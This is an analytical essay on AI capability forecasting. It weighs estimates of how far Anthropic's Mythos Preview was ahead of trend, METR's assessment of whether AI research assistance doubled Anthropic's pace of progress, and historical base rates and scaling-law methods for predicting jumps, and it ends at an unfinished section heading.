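Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview mainly because of its cybersecurity skills, and the estimates differ most in that field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* pooled a smaller set of tests and found that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead, compared with 1.4 months for GPT-5.5.

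One reason is that the two analyses used results from different versions of the model. Some testers had an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, while partners received a much stronger version in April. *How good is Mythos?* recorded no successful attempts on the harder of two simulated networks built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch reports that the April version succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts on that network.

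The benchmarks differed too. The pooled estimate gave weight to CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch considers that test nearly saturated, and newer tests leave more room for higher scores. On ExploitBench, Anthropic measured 9.9 out of 16 for Mythos Preview and 3.7 for Opus 4.7, while the same two models were only ten percentage points apart on CyberGym.

The pooled estimate also used the median lead across tests. If most tests are too easy to show a large lead, the median will be small even when the few hard tests show a large one. Epoch's estimate is more convincing because it uses the April version and harder tests. It is good evidence of a jump in one field, but it can't show that the model was equally far ahead in others.

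### Was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI?

Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and compared them with the scores of other companies' models. Claude models had usually been behind OpenAI's, but Mythos Preview moved narrowly ahead. Naam concluded that Anthropic had caught up and that the industry had not accelerated.

The conversion is rough, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that at least one older model's score doesn't match the public figure. The conversion also starts from the AECI, so it can't independently check Anthropic's data. But the estimates based on public benchmarks point the same way. Opus 4.6 had a public ECI score of 155.2 when Epoch's industry trend was at about 157.1. The estimates for Mythos Preview are 160.4 and 161.5, compared with about 159.5 on the trend. Anthropic therefore went from a month and a half behind the industry trend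 to about one or two months ahead of it.

In total it gained 2.5 to 3.5 months on the industry, and roughly 50% to 70% of that was catching up. Naam is right that the industry's frontier barely left its trend. Every record-holder on Epoch's later line is within about two points of it, and Mythos Preview would have been too.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3* (2026), still prefers to compare Claude models only with each other. Earlier ones did relatively badly on the public index, and Mythos Preview probably has similar weaknesses, so its rise to the top would itself be a break from the trend in Claude models. This is a reasonable objection to using the industry trend to forecast Anthropic's next model, but the industry trend is still the right one for measuring how quickly the best available AI is improving.

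### What later models showed

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on several important benchmarks but trailed Mythos Preview. On the AECI, Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead of it, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above. If all of Anthropic's models had begun improving faster, Opus 4.7 should have been well above the line too. Opus 4.8, released in late May, also stayed on the old trend line.

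These two models say little about whether Mythos Preview would speed up later work, because Anthropic had little time to use it in building Opus 4.7. Claude Mythos 5 provides a better test. It is the same model as Claude Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and it set a new AECI record in June. Starting from Mythos Preview's score of 158.9, the different rates of progress predict the following scores:

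| Rate after Mythos Preview | 9 June 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 points a year (old rate) | 161.3 | 162.9 |
| 28.8 points a year | 163.9 | 167.4 |
| 67.4 points a year | 170.5 | 178.8 |
| Measured score (95% interval) | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), Mythos 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3), Claude Opus 5 |

Both scores fit a jump followed by progress at the old rate. They rule out a rate of 67.4 points a year, but are weaker evidence against 28.8 points a year because the starting score is also uncertain. Anthropic also interprets the June result as the old trend line shifted upwards. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the model roughly on trend, though the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its ability.

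The pattern continued with Mythos 5.1 in September. By then, Anthropic had recalculated the index, and the new model scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5. The old rate would have added about 3.4 points in three months.

Claude Fable 5's public score is also evidence against a faster industry trend. In June, it was only about two weeks ahead of the trend line Epoch AI fitted. If Mythos Preview was one or two months ahead in April, the industry's lead over the trend had shrunk by June.

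All of this evidence comes from models that Anthropic has released or described in detail. Anthropic's August figures include stronger unreleased models, and the 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 that Mowshowitz reported draws on them. The Mythos Preview step probably accounts for part of that speed-up. By the formula above, a single five-month gain produces a ratio of 1.5 over a ten-month window.

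### A larger model

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic trained a larger model with more compute. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Opus, and Todd takes this as a sign that it is about five times as large (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Price is an imperfect guide to size, since a company short of computing power may charge more.

But an increase of that size would be enough to explain the gain of 5.8 AECI points. A tenfold increase in training compute adds 9 to 15 ECI points on the two slopes used earlier. If an AECI point is worth about the same, a gain of 5.8 points would take between 2.4 and 4.4 times as much compute. A network five times as large, trained on the same amount of text, would use five times as much compute.

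Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ operations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that this roughly matches the industry's long-run compute trend. If so, the increase in compute was unusually large for Anthropic but ordinary for the industry, which would explain why the model stands out against Anthropic's trend line but hardly at all against the industry's.

Opus 4.7 fits this account, since it came out at almost the same time as Mythos Preview, belongs to a smaller class of model and showed no jump. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took its place on the old trend as confirmation that size explains the gain. Opus 5 is harder to explain by size. Anthropic describes it as the first Opus-class model above the old trend, and it scored almost the same as Mythos 5. Either Anthropic made the Opus class larger, or it found a way to get similar results from a smaller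 model, which could be done by training Opus 5 on outputs from a Mythos model.

### A research advance

Anthropic says that it can trace the identifiable gains to specific advances, which it is keeping secret, and that human researchers made these advances without significant help from AI.

This is compatible with a larger model. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic worked out how to make good use of a network of this size. If so, neither the size nor the advance would have achieved much alone. Measuring how much each contributed would require two more models, one the size of Opus with the advance and one the size of Mythos Preview without it. Opus 4.7 might be the one with the advance, but only Anthropic knows whether it used the same methods. Opus 5 rose three months later, as one would expect if an advance had spread from the largest model to the others.

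### Help from AI

Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that AI assistance had not doubled its pace of progress:

- Interviews with the researchers behind the advances found no significant help from the models of the time.
- Any acceleration that went into building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, and Anthropic had not yet observed how much Mythos Preview itself contributed to later ones.
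- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculates that this less than doubles overall progress, partly because experiments also need compute.
- Early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview turned out to be exaggerated when Anthropic looked into them.

Only the interviews are direct evidence about how Anthropic built the model. The survey and the exaggerated discoveries concern what Mythos Preview could do once it was built, and the point about timing only changes which models would be credited. Anthropic was also testing whether its pace had doubled, so it might not have mentioned a smaller contribution from AI.

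A smaller contribution is plausible but would explain little of the lead. Todd thinks even Mythos Preview raised the overall pace of progress by only about 20%. At that rate, half a year of work would produce a little over one month of the roughly five-month lead. The models Anthropic had while building Mythos Preview were weaker, so they probably contributed less.

### The choice of benchmarks

The AECI may also exaggerate the gain. Todd's best guess is that it contains more programming and long tasks than the public index, where mathematics matters more among the strongest models. Anthropic may train its models with its internal tests in mind, but that would have raised the scores of earlier Claude models too, so it would create a jump only if the bias were stronger for Mythos Preview.

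Benchmark choice can't explain the whole gain, because Anthropic also gained about three months on the industry on public tests. It could explain much of the difference between that three-month gain and the five-month gain on the AECI. Todd still gives more weight to Anthropic's index, arguing that programming and long tasks matter most for automating AI research.

A larger model, probably made useful by new research, is therefore the most likely main cause. Outsiders can't confirm this without knowing the model's size, its training compute and what the advance was. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail about the advance, but the public has only the company's account of it. Anthropic could settle the benchmark question more easily by publishing AECI scores for its last ten models with the internal tests left out.

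## How much of the recent acceleration is caused by AI doing AI research?

Anthropic found that AI had not significantly helped with the research behind Mythos Preview. Seven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a different view of the company's more recent work. Most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR guessed that AI now causes most of the speed-up. The public evidence for the speed-up is much stronger than the evidence that AI causes most of it, because Anthropic allowed METR to publish a trend in test scores but little of the evidence about its cause.

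### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

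Anthropic also shared figures on pre-training and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. He may be right, but METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

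### The measured speed-up

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. Bot Mutiny gives these results, all relative to the pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
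| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about 23 months of progress in a year, 11 more than the old trend would predict. All the estimates are above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but its size depends heavily on the method. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the combined figure follows the industry's frontier, it also fits the evidence that Anthropic spent part of the year catching up with OpenAI.

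The case for continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models. Up to September, Anthropic's Mythos models were consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out and raise the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a recent Claude Haiku system card.

Unreleased models can also make the line on a chart too steep. If the chart dates them from when they were ready but dates older models from their public release, the newest points appear too early. Moving the last point two months later would spread the same 23 months of progress over 14 months instead of 12, which lowers the speed-up from 1.9 to about 1.6.

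METR's finding at least did not match its prior expectations. Mowshowitz says its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, not the judgement that research also needs.

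### Anthropic's own estimate was just under two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's rules for managing risks from its models. Under the policy, "dramatic acceleration" begins when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

Anthropic stated publicly in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

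METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review in November, just after Anthropic said in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Estimates range from 1.3 to 3, and no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

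### How much METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old pace, 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7. Assuming that the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

The 80% applies only to the present. METR thinks that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If AI's share rose steadily from 20% in October 2025 to 80% a year later, AI would account for about half of the 11 additional months of progress.

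METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but several other causes are possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment credited hiring, with one ranking it first among the causes and the other placing it in the top two. A third favoured a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted. Hiring can explain an acceleration only if the research staff grew faster than before or the new people were unusually good.

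### Cotra's calculation of the speed-up researchers would need

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates this larger speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The calculation starts from the idea that capability depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so better algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. If algorithms used to contribute a share s of progress, then

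overall speed-up = 1 + s × (algorithmic speed-up − 1)

To double the overall pace of progress, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast if s is one half, or 2.5 times as fast if s is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, which in the standard Cobb-Douglas formula from economics gives

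algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Cotra's last assumption is that good ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate, so help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the faster pace. For example, if steady progress used to require research labour to double every year, then, ignoring compute, progress at twice the pace would require it to quadruple every year. Hiring would still supply one doubling and AI would have to supply the other, so a fivefold speed-up from AI at the start of the year would need to become tenfold by the end. Cotra estimates that the speed-up today is about tenfold,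 but describes this figure as very uncertain.

This means that researchers do everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading. It is different from each researcher becoming a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The answer depends heavily on how large the acceleration is. The table applies Cotra's first two steps with s set to one half. The first two rows take METR's 80% of the acceleration in the lower and main estimates (1.4 and 1.9), and the last row uses Cotra's doubling. The final column uses Greenblatt's suggested exponent of 0.55 for labour.

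| Overall speed-up due to AI | Algorithmic speed-up | Labour needed (exponent 0.5) | Labour needed (exponent 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 times | 4.9 times |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 times | 7.4 times |

Diminishing returns would raise all of these figures, but researchers would need a smaller speed-up if AI also helped them learn more from each experiment, or if Anthropic's compute for experiments had grown faster than before. The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for scarce compute. If it can't, progress might not double however much the researchers sped up.

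The calculation is therefore also a test of METR's guess. If researchers are working only two or three times as fast, AI can hardly be the main cause of a doubling.

### What staff report, and what their code shows

Anthropic's staff now informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, according to Cotra, close to the tenfold estimate. In an earlier system card, discussed in a thread quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, heavy users of the company's models reported a median speed-up of twofold and a mean above threefold. By March 2026, the median was about fourfold. In July, METR (2026) compared that figure with the roughly twofold speed-up in its own survey and warned that both should be treated with a great deal of caution.

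People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by about 20% on average. They had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.2 ÷ 0.8), an error that would reduce a reported 12-fold speedup to 8-fold. Nobody knows whether the error at Anthropic is larger or smaller, since its staff have far more experience with AI and much better models.

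Survey design can add further errors. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Staff may also mean different things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which Anthropic would have to value AI assistance as much as having its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour, without AI or burnout. The author thought it very unlikely that the company's models were that useful.

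Code output is a measure that doesn't rely on opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what the eightfold increase implies for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and their other work is no faster, the same kind of formula gives a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than Kwa assumes.

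Code quality matters more. In METR's trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that estimate is very imprecise. Correcting for the extra lines, and for AI helping less with important code than with minor code, reduces the speed-up to about 2. Researchers also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. If AI makes a task 20 times faster but the task is worth only a twentieth as much as ordinary work, the researcher gains nothing over doing ordinary work. Kwa's central estimate is a speed-up of about 2.5 from coding alone, and help with other work would raise it.

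The table shows what the different estimates would mean for overall progress, using Cotra's first two steps in reverse and ignoring diminishing returns.

| Estimate | Researcher speed-up | Implied overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | About 2 | 1.2 |
| Kwa, from code in the second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's staff, March 2026 | About 4 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's staff, autumn 2026 | About 12 | 2.2 |

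Only the last row is consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, and it rests on the least formal evidence. But the lower figures are older, so the speed-up may have grown since then.

The code figures are more informative about when AI began to matter. Kwa reports that code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the next quarter. By the same method, the 2.5 figure implies a researcher speed-up of about 1.6 and an overall speed-up of only about 1.1. AI coding agents therefore probably did not start the acceleration in late 2025, though they could account for much of it by the autumn of 2026.

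### Did Anthropic get the reinforcement learning gain a year late?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* responds to METR's report with an explanation that does not require AI to be doing AI research. Progress at the industry's frontier sped up in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. The writer, nostalgebraist, argues that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then led the field for some time. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, and that change is visible on the public ECI even without unreleased models.

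Each company's pace roughly doubled once and then held steady, so the frontier is not moving at four times its original rate. Nobody credited coding agents with the first break, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that both breaks may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic may have adopted it later.

Public scores from Epoch AI support the difference in timing:

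| Company | First and last model | ECI scores | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 126 to about 129 | About 3 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 136.6 to 150.0 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 130.0 to 142.3 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 142.3 to 162.5 | 19 |

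Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of about 1.4 between the last two rows. Given Epoch's interval for Claude Sonnet 4, the factor could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4, so these scores can't confirm a doubling or show exactly when it began. They also make the two breaks look less alike than nostalgebraist suggests. OpenAI was improving slowly before its break, while Anthropic, before its own, was already improving almost as fast as OpenAI did afterwards.

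Anthropic also released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, several months before its pace is supposed to have changed. The explanation therefore works only if the company did not substantially expand reinforcement learning until later that year. This is possible, since OpenAI's large increase came after its first reasoning model. It would also be consistent with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. METR saw how Anthropic divided its compute, but that information is not public.

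The cause of the first break is not fully settled either, but it may be enough for nostalgebraist's argument that OpenAI's pace increased and stayed high for a long time without much help from AI agents. A year of faster progress at Anthropic could have a similarly ordinary cause.

METR and nostalgebraist disagree more about why the acceleration has continued than about why it began. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, which also fits the code figures. But it attributes most of today's faster pace to AI, and Cotra confirms that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this.

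### A jump followed by a smaller acceleration

Another account is that capabilities jumped at Mythos Preview and then improved moderately faster than before. When dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines, a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fitted the scores well. The new rate is 1.69 times the old one if the speed-up starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to make use of it.

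The table below shows why these accounts are hard to tell apart using the data. It assumes a five-month jump on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff began using the early version, and gives the lead over the old trend in months.

| Date | 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 | Jump, then the old rate | Jump, then 1.63 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| October 2026 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
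| October 2027 | 22 | 5 | 17 |

By October 2026, the steady acceleration and the jump with a smaller acceleration differ by only one month of progress. That is less than the uncertainty in Anthropic's estimate for Mythos 5, whose interval extended about four AECI points to either side, or more than three months at the old rate. But the two accounts have very different implications for the causes. If the jump came from a larger model, AI assistance has to explain only the 1.6-fold speed-up that followed, which requires a much smaller contribution from AI than a doubling.

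dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. Help from a new model takes time to appear in later ones, because researchers have to learn to use it and then train something with the results. dprkay guesses that improvements to pre-training take three to six months longer to appear than improvements to post-training.

The recent trend for Opus models alone is a rise of about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If both trends continued, the Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos models. Training on outputs from Mythos models could explain a temporary catch-up, though dprkay thinks this is only part of the explanation. The scores are also uncertain enough that the apparent change of pace could be noise.

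A combination of a one-off jump, non-AI changes in late 2025, and growing help from AI in 2026 would fit all of this evidence. In that case, AI's current share of the acceleration could be as high as METR's 80%, but the published data are also compatible with less than half.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions, and METR has already seen some of the relevant data:

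| Observation | If AI assistance is the main cause | If reinforcement learning arrived late | If it was mostly a one-off jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lead over its old trend in 2027 | Keeps growing, perhaps faster | Grows, then slows as further expansion becomes too expensive | Stays about the same |
| Reinforcement learning's share of compute in 2025 | No particular change needed | Rises sharply before the break | No particular change needed |
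| Efficiency of pre-training | Improves faster | Continues at the old rate | At most a single step |
| Other companies with equally good agents | Speed up again | Do not speed up again | Do not speed up again |

An experiment could measure AI's contribution more directly. Kwa reports that METR could not run another trial in which some developers worked without AI, because developers' preference for using it had become too strong. A company could instead give a new model to randomly chosen teams several weeks before the rest, then compare how much each group's work improved the next training run. This would measure the effect of the latest model, but not of all AI assistance.

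Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's internal data count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI researchers' use of AI has risen by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor have also risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. If AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, the argument goes, OpenAI's similar models should have had a visible effect at OpenAI too. The objection has some force, but the number of experiments would also level off if compute limited how many a company could run. Researchers could still be making faster progress by choosing and designing their experiments better.

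Pre-training at OpenAI seems to have improved abruptly. In a report of 24 November, METR analysed the company's data and found that pre-training loss, the error in predicting text, had begun to fall faster. Late reinforcement learning would not explain this, because pre-training comes first. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that does not depend on AI doing research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together. In this account, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply all the delayed improvements at once and then quickly increase compute. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but argues that METR should have listed it as a possible explanation.

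## Can a jump be forecast before the model is trained?

The causes of a jump are often in place long before the model is released, but outsiders see little of them. So a forecaster might start with how often technologies have jumped in the past.

### How often other technologies have jumped

The largest survey of this kind is by AI Impacts. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the survey's results for 37 trends, including the height of the tallest structure, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the temperature at which materials superconduct. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump, and offered a bounty for suggestions.

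The researchers measured, in years, how far each new record was ahead of the earlier trend. They called a lead of at least ten years a discontinuity and a lead of more than a hundred years a large one. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the record to be clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend. Several people did this work over at least four years, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* (2019). Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable.

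| Type of discontinuity | Events |
|---|---|
| Robust, more than 100 years | 10 |
| Robust, 10 to 100 years | 5 |
| At least 10 years, but with an unclear earlier trend | 48 |

About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. These jumps supplied 14% of all progress in an average trend.

Several of the largest jumps in past technologies happened when a technology that had been improving steadily crossed a threshold. Early aircraft were about as fast as ocean liners but could not fly far. When an aircraft first crossed the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts (2015) measures that flight as a 351-year discontinuity, meaning that it equaled 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Someone who had followed aircraft speed and range separately could have predicted the jump.

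Other jumps had less predictable causes. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered physical process and had enormous funding. They were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while earlier explosives were at most about twice as powerful. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, seems to have existed mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted to build it.

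Jumps were also much more common in product features, such as ship size, than in other measures (4.6 per trend compared with 0.7). A designer can often improve one feature by sacrificing others. By analogy, jumps should be more common on single AI benchmarks than on a broad index, and they have been.

### Why the survey says little about AI

AI Impacts chose trends that people suspected contained jumps, so Grace says the share with a large discontinuity is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Only two of the trends, chess programs and image recognition, concerned AI. Neither had a substantial discontinuity, though AlexNet, an image-recognition network, was a few years ahead of a very short trend.

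Leads measured in years are also hard to compare between slow and fast fields. o1, the largest jump considered so far, was about 1.3 years ahead of its trend, far below the survey's ten-year threshold. A ten-year lead on METR's time horizon would mean about 28 extra doublings, which would make the horizon roughly 250 million times as long as the trend predicts. AI could therefore change abruptly without producing a discontinuity by the survey's definition.

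The base rate depends on whether discontinuities are counted per year or per data point. In the survey, large, robust discontinuities occurred in about 0.1% of years per trend but made up 1.4% of new data points. Epoch AI's reasoning series has 13 record-holders in 21 months. The yearly rate implies a 0.2% chance of a large discontinuity among them, while the rate per data point implies 17%. The second figure is probably much too high, because AI companies set records far more often than shipbuilders did, but the survey doesn't show which rate to use.

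The survey's most useful finding for AI may be that jumps often accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The 2024 break in AI fits the pattern, but the evidence from Anthropic's released models after Mythos Preview mostly does not.

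### Extending the trend

The simplest way to forecast a model's score is to extend the line through earlier models' scores. This has worked well when the causes of progress stayed roughly the same. A line through the first six reasoning record-holders, ending with GPT-5, predicted Claude Fable 5's score ten months later to within half a point.

The same method would have failed in 2024. A line fitted that July to Epoch AI's current scores for the five record-holders from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have predicted 129.8 for the day OpenAI released o1. Leaving out GPT-4 would have made the line steeper and raised the prediction to 135.6. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, about 13 points above the first prediction and about 7 above the second.

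The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier growth of warships better. Likewise, someone who expects AI progress to accelerate will see fewer jumps in the same data, because their forecast already includes some of the gain.

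### Predicting loss from smaller training runs

A developer can do better than extend a public trend, because it can train small versions of the planned model first. The usual target is loss, the error in predicting text. For a fixed training recipe it falls smoothly:

L = E + a ÷ C^k

C is training compute, E is the unavoidable part of the loss, and the developer estimates E, a and k from the small runs. Suppose the avoidable part is 0.50 at 10²¹ operations and 0.40 at 10²². Each tenfold increase in compute cuts this part by a fifth, so it should be about 0.20 at 10²⁵.

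OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. According to the GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, using models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. The final loss closely matched the prediction.

Loss is predictable partly because it is an average over a very large amount of text, in which the ups and downs of individual skills largely cancel out. Averaging also makes loss a poor guide to any one skill. If a skill affects one word in 100,000, and the model's loss on those words suddenly falls by 3, the average falls by only 0.00003, which is too small to see on the loss curve.

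### Predicting abilities

To predict a benchmark score, researchers often first predict the loss and then estimate how the score depends on it. The second step is difficult if all the small models score near zero. The following example uses two S-shaped curves that agree about small models but disagree about large ones:

| Training compute | Success rate if the ability appears early | Success rate if it appears late |
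|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ operations | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| 10²³ operations | 12% | 0.25% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 88% | 12% |

On a 200-question test, the small model would solve an average of 0.5 questions in the first case and 0.01 in the second. It would usually score zero in both, so the developer couldn't tell which curve the model was on. More attempts at each question would help, because the true success rates differ by a factor of about 50.

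OpenAI used models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on all but the 15 hardest problems in HumanEval, a programming test. It grouped the problems by difficulty, and the predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI also reported that a trend reversed on a test of whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew at the time. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 did very well.

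In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 public models instead of training small ones. They found that a few underlying numbers explained most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that these numbers rose steadily with compute within each family of models. They could then predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests and the results of weaker models. But a model's scores on simpler tests don't exist until it has been trained. Anyone forecasting earlier has to assume how efficiently the new family will use its compute, and a change in that efficiency may cause a jump.

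Another approach is to make an ability appear early by finetuning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models on examples of a task they could not otherwise do. With more examples, weaker models began to succeed. They measured how the capability a model needed to succeed changed with the number of examples, then extrapolated back to a model with no special training. In some cases they correctly predicted whether an ability would appear in models with up to four times the compute. On the two slopes used earlier, a fourfold increase in compute corresponds to about 5 to 9 ECI points, or roughly five to eight months of progress at the recent rate.

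Later tests had less success predicting scores on individual benchmarks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published results and found that scores followed a simple, predictable relationship with loss in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. The limits that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the best post-trained scores held up better, except in mathematics.

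For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues predicted only the second half of a run from the first, a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's. Cheng and colleagues found such forecasts much less reliable outside mathematics.

### Why a new method breaks the forecast

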